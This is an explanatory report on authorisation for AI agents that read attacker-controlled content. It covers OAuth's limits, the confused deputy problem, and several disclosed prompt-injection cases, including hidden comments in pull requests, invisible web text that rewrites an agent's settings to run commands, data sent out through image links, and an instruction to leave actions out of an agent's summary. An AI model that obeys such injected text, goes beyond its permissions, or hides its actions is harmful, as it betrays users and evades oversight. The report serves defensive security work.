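# Authorisation for software agents that read attacker-influenced content

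## Agents, delegated access and the confused deputy

A software agent is a program that runs a language model in a loop, carries out the actions the model proposes and feeds the results back to it. People use agents to answer support tickets, sort email, fill in web forms and write code. For nearly all of this work, an agent needs access to accounts and data that belong to someone else, usually the person who gave it the task. Authorisation determines which actions a program may take with that access. The usual mechanism is OAuth, a standard whose current version dates from 2012. It lets a user delegate part of her access to a program without giving it her password.

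Anyone can write a ticket, web page or email that an agent reads, and the text in it can change what the model proposes next. The agent may then use a permission its user granted to do something the user never wanted. This problem is older than the web. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when it holds one party's authority and another party leads it to misuse that authority.

### The agent loop

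A language model only takes in and produces text. To open a mailbox or move money, it depends on the runtime, the ordinary code around the model that holds credentials and executes tool calls. A tool is any function the runtime offers the model, such as a database query, a web request or a refund form. The deployer, the organisation that configures and runs the agent, picks the tools and writes the standing instructions. Many public tools use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026.

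*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, describes the agent loop in six steps. A user or another program gives the agent a request. The runtime gathers the available context (the deployer's instructions, the request, descriptions of the tools, results of earlier calls) and sends it to the model. The model returns output that selects a tool. The runtime invokes the tool. The tool returns a result, and the runtime may add it to the context and call the model again. When the model or the runtime's own logic determines that the task is complete, the agent reports to the user or program that made the request.

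In the third step, the model usually outputs a structured call that names a tool and gives values for its arguments, such as the refund tool with an amount of $12 and order number 88. An operation is a tool together with its concrete arguments. The difference between a tool and an operation matters for permissions because the same refund tool can return a delivery charge or empty an account.

A well-built agent never passes the credential through the model. Kasselman and colleagues forbid doing so, so that no text can make the model disclose a token. This protects the token, but text can still influence which operation the model chooses. The runtime attaches the credential to whatever call the model proposes, unless other code blocks it.

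Browser agents run the same loop on web pages. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes how the framework turns the current page into text for the model, the model returns actions such as "click" or "type", and the framework performs them in a browser. If the user is already signed in to a website in that browser, the credential is the session cookie, and the website receives every request the agent sends as the user's own.

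Because each result shapes the next call, an agent can recover from a failed search or follow a lead from one record to another. Those results can also contain text written by outsiders, which then influences what the agent does next. Surapani and colleagues point out that an email inbox is both a resource the agent needs permission to read and a source of messages from outsiders.

### One channel for instructions and data

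A language model receives everything in its context as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. The deployer's instructions and a stranger's email carry different levels of trust, but the same network layers process both, and *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) notes that models have no hard architectural boundary between the two.

Developers wrap each part of a model's input in role tags that label it as coming from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to give a tool's output less authority than a user's request. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how strongly those tags affect how a model internally represents each part. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations, using identical text in different tags so that the classifiers could only pick up the effect of the tag. They then wrapped an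 entire conversation in user tags. The classifiers still gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and 2% of being user text, so style outweighed the tags. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most.

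Prompt injection is text in attacker-influenced content that the model treats as an instruction. Attacker-influenced content is any text the agent reads that someone other than the user or deployer could have written or altered. Hossen's examples include shared documents, tickets, knowledge-base pages, reviews and third-party guides. David C dates the term "prompt injection" to 2022 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In his example, a recruiter's system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate with no access to the system hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from cases where the attacker types to the model directly. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated it early on against Bing Chat and several purpose-built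 applications. An injection succeeds only if the model follows it.

The name "prompt injection" suggests a comparison with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's values to the database separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts each token from all the tokens before it. He expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the same kind.

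Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn that expectation into a theorem. Part of the argument concerns whether anything inside the model could reliably recover where a piece of text came from. Take the model's internal representations of trusted text and of untrusted text as two probability distributions. If the two sources are equally likely, the lowest error any classifier can achieve in telling them apart is

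error = ½ × (1 − TV(trusted, untrusted))

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. The error is zero only when there is no overlap. At the model's input there is always some, because a word like "write" maps to the same vector whoever wrote it. For deeper layers, where context has altered the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and do not prove it.

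Untrusted text also feeds into the same computation that selects tool calls. They conclude from both points that no mechanism inside the model can guarantee that its control decisions depend only on what untrusted text means, and not on how someone encoded it. A model with this property could still obey every plainly worded instruction in a ticket, so an agent's user needs a stronger guarantee than the one the theorem rules out. The theorem excludes only a guarantee, so it does not imply any success rate for real attacks, and it does not apply where code outside the model decides whether a call goes ahead.

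Measured success rates for prompt injection have fallen a long way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from summer 2026. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. But an attacker who can file support tickets for free can try more than 15 times, and when an attempt works, the damage depends on what the agent has permission to do.

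### Authentication and authorisation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the two because they fail in different ways. An agent can prove its identity and present a valid token but still lack the user's authority for the action it is about to take. Access control enforces the authorisation decision, for instance by attaching permissions to job roles.

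A request caused by prompt injection still passes authentication, because it comes from the real agent using its real credential. Only a check on the requested action can catch it.

### How OAuth lends access

Before OAuth, a program that needed a user's data on another service commonly asked for the user's password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the consequences. The program had to store the password, often in clear text, and gained far more access than it needed. The user could cut off one program only by changing the password, which cut off all the others too. A break-in at any of them exposed everything the password protected. With OAuth, in Hardt's example, a printing service can fetch a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site without learning her password.

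OAuth separates four roles. Suppose a support worker wants an agent to work in her company's helpdesk system. She is the user ("resource owner" in the standard), who can grant access. The agent is the client, the application that makes requests on her behalf. The helpdesk's programming interface, or API, is the resource server, which holds the tickets and customer records. The authorisation server signs her in, asks for her approval and issues tokens.

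Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt (2026), in *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*, a draft that would replace the 2012 standard, specify the main procedure, the authorisation code flow. Kasselman and colleagues recommend the same flow when a user delegates access to an agent. It runs like this:

1. The runtime generates a long random string, the code verifier, and computes a code challenge from it: challenge = BASE64URL(SHA256(verifier)). SHA256 is a hash function, easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The runtime then directs the worker's browser to the authorisation server, with the agent's client identifier, the challenge, a return address and the scopes it wants. A scope is a named permission, such as "read tickets" or "issue refunds".
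2. The authorisation server compares the return address with the ones the client registered in advance. It signs the worker in and shows her a consent screen that names the agent and the scopes. She approves.
3. The authorisation server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorisation code. The code works once, and the draft recommends that it expire within ten minutes.
4. The runtime sends the code and the original verifier straight to the authorisation server, and authenticates itself if it has credentials of its own. The server hashes the verifier and compares the result with the challenge from step 1. A match shows that the party redeeming the code is the party that asked for it, so a thief who intercepted only the code gets nothing.
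5. The authorisation server returns an access token, and sometimes a refresh token with which the runtime can later obtain new access tokens without troubling the worker.
6. The runtime calls the helpdesk's API and puts the token in a header of the request, in the form "Authorization: Bearer" followed by the token.
7. The resource server checks that the token has not expired, that it covers the requested resource and that it carries the right scope, along with any other policy of its own. Then it serves the request.

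"Bearer" in step 6 means that the token works for whoever holds it. The draft describes OAuth as "an authorization protocol, not an authentication protocol". A separate standard, OpenID Connect, builds on OAuth to tell an application who the user is. OAuth doesn't define any scopes. Each service defines its own list, and the worker consents to scopes from that list, assuming the client will use them as she intends.

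### Hardy's compiler

Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), using a story he calls nearly true. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users started it with the command "RUN (SYSX)FORT" and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let a program write to files in its own directory.

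The billing records, (SYSX)BILL, were in the same directory. A user learned the name and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the company's billing information.

Hardy then goes through the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse output files in other directories, but users had good reasons to put output there. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might want output in it. It could refuse (SYSX)BILL by name, but other files there were also sensitive. The code was correct until the staff added the licence, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every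 place where the compiler wrote a file.

Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler running with authority from two sources. The user's authority, which came with the RUN command, was meant for writing the debugging file, and the compiler's own licence was meant for writing the statistics. The compiler could not specify which authority it was using for a given write. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but soon found that some applications needed more than two. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens that each name a resource and carry the right to use it.

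In Hossen's account of the confused deputy, the deputy takes authority from one party and the name of the object from another, and nothing checks that the two belong together. Cross-site request forgery is a well-known example on the web, in which one site composes a request and the user's browser attaches her cookies for a different site to it. With an agent, the authority comes from the user's token or session, and the text the agent reads can supply the file name, account or amount.

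The agent is more exposed than the compiler in one way, because any sentence on a web page it reads may end up as an argument to a tool. Whoever overwrote the billing file had to run the compiler and fill in a field meant for a file name, but someone who writes a web page can influence the agent without calling it or filling in a field. David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. He says programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a model he sees only ways to reduce the likelihood and harm of confusion.

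### The refund ticket

The support worker from the OAuth example asks her agent to answer ticket 4711 and refund the $12 delivery charge if the parcel was late. The ticket concerns order 88. The agent has tools to read tickets, look up orders and delivery records, issue refunds, export the customer list and send replies. Its token carries scopes for all of these because the worker uses them all in her job.

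The customer who wrote the ticket controls only its text, so he cannot alter the worker's instruction, access the runtime or obtain the token. He can still try four attacks, and each would pass the checks in step 7 of the OAuth flow because the token would be valid and have a suitable scope.

- (A) The ticket asks for an export of the customer list. The task never called for an export of anything.
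- (B) The ticket asks for a refund of $900 to another card. The worker did tell the agent to use the refund tool, but for a different amount and not for that card.
- (C) The ticket states that the parcel was late when in fact it came on time. This is a false statement and contains no instruction, so it is not even prompt injection in the strict sense. The operation it leads to, a $12 refund to order 88, is exactly the one the worker described.
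- (D) The ticket asks the agent to include another customer's address in its answer. The worker asked for a reply to this ticket, and the reply goes to the right person, but it now contains someone else's private data.

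## What OAuth assumes about the client and the token

The four attacks in the refund ticket pass OAuth's checks because OAuth's designers left the client's conduct to its developer and its user. Most of the assumptions behind that choice are written down, some in Hardt's 2012 framework and others in *Bearer Token Usage*, a companion standard Hardt wrote with Michael Jones the same year. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt (2013) worked through the attacks on the protocol one by one in *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations*. Hardt and colleagues last revised their OAuth 2.1 draft in September 2026. It would replace both the 2012 framework and *Bearer Token Usage*, and their working group plans to submit it for approval in December 2026.

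### An identified program

Before a client can ask for access, its developer registers it with the authorisation server. Hardt says the developer must state the client's type, its return addresses and any other information the server requires, such as a name, website and description. The server then issues a client identifier, a unique string that represents the registration. Lodderstedt and colleagues explain that earlier authentication protocols typically did not take into account which software was acting for the user. OAuth does so partly because a client can act while the user is away.

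Registering a client establishes little about how it will behave. Hardt classifies clients solely by whether they can keep their own credentials secret, so a web application on a secure server is "confidential" and an app on someone's phone is "public". Neither classification limits what the client does with its access. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, OAuth offers no protection against malicious applications, and the user alone is responsible for the trustworthiness of any native application she installs.

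Registration implicitly assumes that a client will behave consistently, though none of these documents states this outright. A name and a description help users only if they can expect the program to keep working as described. The 2013 threat model comes closest to stating the assumption, because it covers only clients tied to a particular deployment, whose developers know the resource server's addresses and the possible scopes when they write the code. It excludes a mail program that discovers contact services while running.

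The photo-printing service from Hardt's example fits this description well. Its developer wrote the code that fetches photos, and the service will not start deleting them unless someone changes that code or exploits a bug in it. The helpdesk agent formally fits too, because it talks to one known server with a known list of scopes, but the tickets it reads help determine which requests it makes. The same code, running under the same client identifier, may answer one ticket and export the customer list after reading the next.

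### A secret that stands for permission

Because a bearer token works for whoever holds it, Jones and Hardt treat leakage as the main security concern and base their other recommendations on it. Clients must encrypt their connections and check the server's certificate. They should keep tokens out of page URLs, which end up in browser histories and server logs. Authorisation servers should issue tokens that last an hour or less and name the server they are meant for. Hardt adds that an attacker's chance of guessing a token must be no more than 2⁻¹²⁸.

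A well-built agent, whose runtime never shows the token to the model, can meet all of these requirements.

In Hardt's framework, an access token is a string that represents an authorisation. Its secrecy matters so much because the resource server acts on it without asking the user, and the framework gives the server no way to confirm that the client presenting the token is the one that received it. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe "proof tokens", which close this gap by requiring the client to prove with each use that it is the token's rightful user, for instance by signing the request with a matching secret. DPoP, a later standard, similarly ties OAuth tokens to a private key.

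With either kind of token, the server treats a request as permitted by the user if the right party holds the credential. This is correct only as long as the client sends nothing the user wouldn't want.

### Consent and scope, fixed in advance

The consent screen should show the user the client, the scopes and how long the access will last. Hardt then leaves it to the user to "review the information in the context of the current client". Lodderstedt and colleagues call transparency to the user a key element of OAuth, and think the user can probably recognise certain attacks better than the server can.

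The OAuth threat model includes the risk that a user grants too much access because the scope or the client's identity is unclear to her. It recommends explaining scopes in plain terms and granting less to clients that the server has less reason to trust. Jones and Hardt intend scope values for programs, not for display to users, so someone has to turn each technical string into a sentence that a user, such as a support worker, can judge.

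Suppose the worker reads "issue refunds", knows exactly what it means and wants the agent to have that scope. She consents once, when she connects the agent to the helpdesk, and refresh tokens keep it connected. Ticket 4711 is written weeks later, so although she understood the scope, she could not have taken the ticket's text into account when she consented.

Some agents have no consenting user. In what Hardt calls the client credentials grant, a program obtains a token on its own behalf, or under an earlier arrangement with the authorisation server. The deployer chooses the scopes when setting up the agent, again before anyone knows what it will read.

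Lodderstedt and colleagues call scopes "the OAuth way to explicitly manage the power associated with an access token". Scopes can be fairly specific. Jones and Hardt reproduce an online video example whose scope names one channel, HBO, and two ratings, G and PG-13. An authorisation server can also limit how many times a token can be used and make payment tokens expire within minutes.

All of these limits take effect before the client decides what to do. If the helpdesk's "issue refunds" scope doesn't restrict the amount or the card, a single-use token for that scope will authorise a $900 refund if that is the first refund the agent attempts.

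### The attackers OAuth was built to resist

Lodderstedt and colleagues assume a powerful attacker. He has full access to the network between the client and both servers, and unlimited resources. Two of the three parties to the protocol may also collude against the third. For example, he may control both the client and the authorisation server and use them to trick the user. The threat model lists fifty threats, and most of them belong to one of these groups:

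| What the attacker does | Examples |
|---|---|
| Steals or guesses a credential | Extracts a client's secret from its program file; clones a phone; reads tokens from a database or a log |
| Impersonates a server or client | Sets up a false login page to collect passwords, or a false resource server to collect tokens |
| Runs a malicious client | Poses as a known application; simulates the user's consent |
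| Manipulates the user's browser | Hides an "Authorize" button under a harmless one; forges a redirect |
| Uses a token at the wrong server | Takes a token meant for one resource server and tries it on another |
| Exhausts a server | Floods it with requests for codes or tokens |

The customer behind the refund ticket, by contrast, only writes text that an honest client reads. Three of the fifty threats involve an attacker in a position close to his.

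In "user session impersonation", the attacker intercepts a user's authorisation code on its way to the client and then submits it to the client. The client exchanges the code for a token and uses the token for the attacker's benefit, even changing the user's data as the attacker directs. Lodderstedt and colleagues point out that authenticating the client does not help, because the client that obtains the token is the legitimate one. Client authentication does not help against a misdirected agent for the same reason. But user session impersonation requires the attacker to intercept a secret first, and an encrypted, authenticated return address prevents that interception.

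An attacker can forge a redirect without stealing a secret. He obtains an authorisation code for his own account and tricks the victim's browser into delivering it to the client. The client then connects the victim's session to the attacker's account, and the victim may upload private files there. To prevent this, the client creates an unguessable "state" value at the start of the flow and checks that the same value comes back.

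In the third attack, the attacker only sends input to honest clients. He uses a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to send random authorisation codes to many clients' return addresses. Each client opens an encrypted connection to the authorisation server to try to redeem the invalid code, and together these connections overload the server. The attacker stays hidden behind the clients, but the attack doesn't let him use anyone's permissions.

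The threat model includes an attacker who controls only what honest clients receive, but the inputs it considers are protocol messages, such as codes and redirects. None of the fifty threats involves ordinary content, such as a ticket or a photo caption, leading an honest client to misuse a valid token. Protocol messages are also much easier to defend. A client can compare a returned "state" value with the one it created, but it has no correct version of a customer's ticket to compare against.

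Hardt's framework briefly covers code injection, in which a program uses outside input without sanitising it and the input changes the program's logic. This describes quite accurately what happens to an agent. The framework requires clients and authorisation servers to sanitise every value they receive and validate it where possible, especially "state" and the return address. Sanitising works when a program can tell dangerous characters from harmless ones, but a sentence asking for a refund contains no dangerous characters. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection applies here too.

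These gaps were reasonable at the time. In 2013 a photo's caption could not redirect a printing service unless the service had a bug, and fixing bugs was the developer's job. Since then, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) has extended the threat model to reflect practical experience and OAuth's broader use, and has deprecated some less secure modes of operation. A draft, *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2025), extends it again to threats that researchers have found since the earlier documents.

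### An injected call at the resource server

Suppose the token in attack B, the $900 refund to another card, is self-contained, meaning that it holds its own details under the authorisation server's digital signature. According to Lodderstedt and colleagues, such a token usually contains information about the user and the client, a period of validity and an audience, which is the server that should accept the token. This token also lists its scopes.

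The runtime obtains the token at 9:00, and it is valid for an hour. At 9:20 the agent reads ticket 4711. The model follows the text in it and proposes a refund of $900 on order 88 to the card the ticket names. The runtime attaches the token and sends the request to the helpdesk's API, which makes four checks:

| Check | What the server looks for | What it finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The authorisation server signed the token, and nobody has altered it since | A valid signature | Pass |
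| Expiry | The token is still valid | 9:20, with expiry at 10:00 | Pass |
| Audience | The token is meant for this server | The helpdesk's own address | Pass |
| Scope | The token covers the requested function | "Issue refunds" | Pass |

Jones and Hardt define three errors that a server can return. A forged or expired token produces "invalid_token" with HTTP status 401, and a token meant for another server should too. A token without the required scope produces "insufficient_scope" with status 403, and a malformed request produces "invalid_request". None of these applies to the refund request, which is well formed and carries a valid token with the required scope, so the helpdesk pays the refund.

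The first three checks examine only the token. The scope check also uses the request, but only to identify the function being called. None of the four examines the amount or the card, so the worker's own $12 refund would produce the same four passes.

Other kinds of token don't change the outcome. If the token is only a reference, the resource server looks it up with the authorisation server and gets back the same user, expiry time and scopes. If it is a proof-of-possession token, the runtime signs the request with its real key. The signature correctly shows that the agent's runtime sent a request for $900, and the server has no grounds to reject it.

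A narrower token would stop attack A. If the worker had never granted the export scope, the request for the customer list would fail with status 403. But she can't remove the refund and reply scopes, because her task needs them, and attacks B, C and D use only those scopes.

### Stolen tokens and misdirected clients

A thief who copies the agent's access token can send requests from his own machine, without involving the model, and use every scope in the token until it expires. OAuth defends well against this attack. A short token lifetime limits the damage, and binding the token to a private key makes the copy useless without the key.

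Refresh token rotation may allow an authorisation server to detect a stolen refresh token. The server issues a new refresh token each time the client uses the old one. If a thief and the real client both have a copy, one of them will sooner or later present an outdated token. The server can't tell which one is the thief, so it revokes access for both.

The customer who wrote ticket 4711 never holds a token. The agent's own runtime sends the request he wants, from its usual address and with its own key. Rotating the token doesn't expose the attack, because only one party is using it. A short token lifetime helps little, because the runtime fetches a new token whenever it needs one. Revoking the agent's access stops the attack but also stops the agent's legitimate work. If the worker reconnects the agent while the ticket is still in the queue, the agent may read it and be misled again.

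Misdirection gives an attacker less control than token theft does. The attacker can trigger only operations that the runtime's tools offer and that his text induces the model to propose, and a good model may ignore the text. But a runtime often holds tokens for several services, so one ticket containing his text might influence calls to all of them, whereas a thief with one token can reach only one service.

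### How far the existing standards can go

Agents benefit from the end of password sharing as much as printing services do. If the agent had the worker's password, an injected instruction could reach everything in her account. Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt warn that in an older OAuth flow that still used passwords, a client could potentially do anything the user could. If the agent has a token instead, an injected instruction can reach only what is covered by the scopes she granted.

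OAuth also leaves finer decisions open by design. Hardt requires the resource server to check a token's expiry and scope but does not prescribe how. The framework lets others define new token types, request parameters and flows, and Hardt expected later work to do so. A resource server can also add its own rules. The helpdesk could stop attack B, whatever the model proposed, by refusing any refund to a card that did not pay for the order. It could stop attack C by checking the delivery record before refunding a delivery charge. A helpdesk that sends $900 to any card on request is arguably at fault whether or not an agent is involved.

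Rules like these can use only what the server knows. Its decision is a function of three things:

decision = f(token, request, server's records)

Suppose order 88 cost $900 and the customer's old card has expired. The worker might tell the agent to refund the whole order to his new card. Or she might tell it to refund only the $12 delivery charge, and the ticket might lead the agent to refund $900 to the new card. If the token, the request and the records are the same in both cases, and only her instructions to the agent differ, the server has to give the same answer. A strict rule would block the refund she wanted in the first case, and a lenient rule would allow the one she didn't want in the second.

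Kasselman and colleagues are more hopeful about the existing standards. Their IETF draft on agents describes how to apply or extend widely deployed protocols, including OAuth, without proposing new ones, and it also sets out to identify gaps. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft, which now continues under another name. Their approach seems right for much of the problem. Existing standards can establish which agent is calling, on whose behalf and at which server, and OAuth could be extended to support a token that permits only a $12 refund to order 88.

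However, a person or program must derive the $12 limit from the worker's instruction before the ticket can influence the result, and code outside the model must then check each call against that limit. In the standard flow, the authorisation server receives a list of scopes and the resource server receives a token and a request, but neither receives the worker's instruction.

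## How tickets, web pages and email have steered agents

In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that an outsider's text could lead agents in five commercial products to misuse valid permissions. The products were a sales platform, an office assistant, a code-hosting service, a web browser and a programming tool. The attacker only had to put text where the agent would read it, without first stealing a token or password.

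### A sales form and an email

Salesforce sells software for keeping records of customers and sales. Its Web-to-Lead feature puts a form on a company's public website and turns each submission into a record of a possible customer, or "lead". Anyone who can open the website can therefore write text into the company's customer database. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building agents, lets employees use an agent to work with those records.

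In July 2025, the security firm Noma Security found a way to exploit Salesforce's Agentforce when used with Web-to-Lead forms, and named it ForcedLeak. *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (Apostol, 2025) describes how an attacker typed instructions into a field of the form. The instructions stayed in the database until an employee used the agent on that lead. The agent then gathered customer data with its ordinary access and sent it to the attacker. According to The Hacker News (2025), the flaw affected every organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead and scored 9.4 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

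Salesforce restricted which outside addresses could receive data, but according to BeyondMachines, a security news site, the list of approved addresses still included a domain whose registration had expired. The researchers bought the domain for $5. The agent had permission to read the records, and the check now approved sending data to a server the researchers controlled.

Salesforce restricted where its agents could send output. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that by 8 September 2025 the company had secured the expired domain and begun to enforce a list of trusted addresses for its agents. Salesforce also said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* that its patches keep agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. This blocks the leak even when the model follows the attacker's text,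 but it does not stop an agent from following an instruction to alter a record inside Salesforce. Nudge Security, a security vendor, therefore also advised companies to treat form submissions as untrusted and to search recent leads for text that reads like instructions.

EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, worked in a similar way through email. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the mail, files and chats she is allowed to open. An attacker could send her an email, and when she later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved that email along with internal documents. The email's text led Copilot to put internal data into the web address of an image. Her browser requested the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without a click from her.

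Copilot read only what the employee could read, so its access checks passed. The researchers also bypassed Microsoft's filters for injected instructions and for outside links. The request left through a Microsoft address that the page's security rules allowed. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, gave it the public identifier CVE-2025-32711 and said it had not affected any customers.

### A pull request read with the reviewer's permissions

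Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for storing code, running automated builds and keeping internal documentation. To change the code, a developer opens a pull request containing the proposed change and a description, and a colleague reviews it. Microsoft provides an MCP server that lets a coding agent do much of this work with the colleague's permissions.

In July 2026, Francisco Rosales of Manifold Security published an attack on coding agents that review pull requests in Azure DevOps. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, explains that the attacker needs access to only one project. He hid instructions in a pull request's description as an HTML comment, which the website doesn't display but the API returns in full. When the reviewer asked her agent to look at the pull request, it opened a confidential wiki page in a project the attacker couldn't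 access and posted the contents as a comment on his pull request. *Invisible Ink* (2026), a post by the vendor Secure.com, adds that the agent also started a software release in that project, and that the hidden text included an instruction to leave all this out of its summary. Rosales got the same result with GitHub's Copilot CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code.

Azure DevOps checked every call against the reviewer's permissions, and every call passed. Reviewers tend to be senior and have access to many projects, so a junior contributor, or someone who has taken over their account, could gain a lot by misdirecting a reviewer's agent.

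Microsoft had already built a partial defence called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can more easily tell it from instructions. It applied spotlighting to the tools that return wiki pages and build results, but not to the one that returns pull request descriptions. Adding it there would make the attack harder, though Underhill notes that spotlighting doesn't eliminate the risk. Microsoft acknowledged the report but had not released a fix by 22 July, according to *Invisible Ink*.

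In August, Microsoft made a hosted version of the server generally available. In InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026), Microsoft engineer Farhan Shahnewaz points out that developers no longer keep an access token in a settings file, where it might leak, and that the assistant inherits exactly the developer's permissions. Both help against token theft, but neither would have stopped Rosales, because his attack used only permissions the developer already had.

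Text on GitHub could also lead an agent to expose credentials. Microsoft's threat researchers examined a tool that runs Claude Code automatically on new issues and pull requests. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment where the agent ran shell commands, but the agent's file-reading tool lacked this protection and could open a system file containing the key for Anthropic's service and possibly other credentials. Anthropic has since mitigated the flaw. A runtime that never deliberately shows a credential to the model can still leak it if one of its tools can read where it is stored.

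### A comment that reached a signed-in browser

Browsers normally stop a script on one site from reading pages on another, so an attacker can't use a Reddit comment to open the reader's Gmail. A browser agent can open both Reddit and Gmail if the user is signed in to both.

The assistant in Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, works this way. In August 2025, Chaikin and Sahib disclosed in *Agentic Browser Security* that a web page could take control of the assistant. They work for Brave, a rival browser company that was developing a similar agent. Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Agentic Browser Security*, quotes their explanation that when a user asked for a summary of a page, Comet passed the page's text to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.

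Beebom's *Perplexity's Comet AI Browser Can Be Hijacked Through Malicious Instructions* describes a demonstration in which an attacker wrote a comment on Reddit. When Comet read the comment, it fetched a one-time login code from the user's Gmail and posted the code on Reddit, where the attacker could read it. Both actions looked normal, because Gmail received a request from a signed-in user's browser and Reddit received a comment from a real account.

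Brave reported the flaw on 25 July 2025. According to Swipe Insight, Perplexity released a fix two days later, and Brave found it incomplete the day after that. The flaw was still partly open when Beebom covered it. Before launching Comet, Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to test the assistant. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) reports that its testers extracted private Gmail data with four injection techniques.

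Brave's researchers recommended separating the web page from the user's request, having software check each proposed action against that request, and requiring confirmation before the browser sends an email.

### A web page that changed the agent's own settings

Kiro is an editor from Amazon Web Services in which an agent writes and runs code. It normally asks the developer to approve risky actions, such as running a command. *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) shows how a web page could bypass these approvals, based on work by Fishbein and Eran Segal of Kodem Security.

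Kiro keeps a settings file that lists the MCP servers it should use, including the exact command that starts each one. The agent could write to this file without approval, and Kiro reloaded it whenever it changed. The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker puts instructions on a page of programming documentation, in white text one pixel high.
2. The developer asks Kiro to fetch the page and approves the fetch.
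3. The agent reads the hidden text and adds a new "server" to the settings file. Its start command is the attacker's program.
4. Kiro reloads the file and runs the program with all the developer's privileges on the machine.

The attack worked within one or two attempts. Kiro sometimes warned that the settings had changed, but it loaded the new settings whatever the developer answered. Fishbein's program sent only the computer's name, the username and the type of operating system to an address on the same machine. An attacker could have used the same method to steal source code or passwords.

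The test somewhat favoured the attacker, because the developer's request told Kiro to fetch the page and follow its instructions. The developer couldn't have known about the invisible instructions, but such a request gives a model more reason to act on a page's text than a request for a summary does. Fishbein maintains that an ordinary request to summarise documentation would be enough for the attack to work.

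AWS told the researchers in April 2026 that it had fixed the flaw, and they confirmed that version 0.11.130 blocked the attack. AWS decided not to give the flaw a CVE identifier. AWS's June bulletin, *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), covers a closely related flaw that another firm, Cymulate, helped to address. That flaw let the agent write to a different file, whose commands run when a developer opens a folder. Versions of Kiro before 0.11 had both flaws.

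Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes an earlier flaw. On the day Kiro came out in July 2025, the agent could reconfigure itself to run arbitrary commands. AWS fixed this within three weeks. Protecting sensitive files one at a time has the same weakness here as it had at Tymshare. But AWS's later fixes, like Salesforce's, restrict an action, so they still work after the page has misled the model.

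An agent's memory can serve the same purpose as a settings file. *Caging the Agents* describes an experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which someone other than the owner persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution" for itself. The agent's memory linked to the document, which outsiders could still edit. A deployer who checked the document when the agent saved the link would have found nothing wrong, but later edits led the agent to try to shut down other agents, remove people from a chat server and send unauthorised emails.

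### Demonstrations and real victims

All five cases were demonstrations by researchers, and none has a known victim. Fishbein ran the Kiro attack on a local server to avoid exposing anyone, and Microsoft said that EchoLeak had not affected customers. In the ForcedLeak, Azure DevOps and Comet cases, the researchers showed what an attacker could take but did not identify anyone who had lost data.

This is less reassuring than it would be for an ordinary break-in. A company usually detects stolen credentials when someone uses them from an unfamiliar place or tries to open something forbidden. Underhill notes that in the Azure DevOps attack all the activity appeared to be authorised. To find a real case, an investigator would have to notice that a reviewer's agent had opened a wiki page unrelated to the review.

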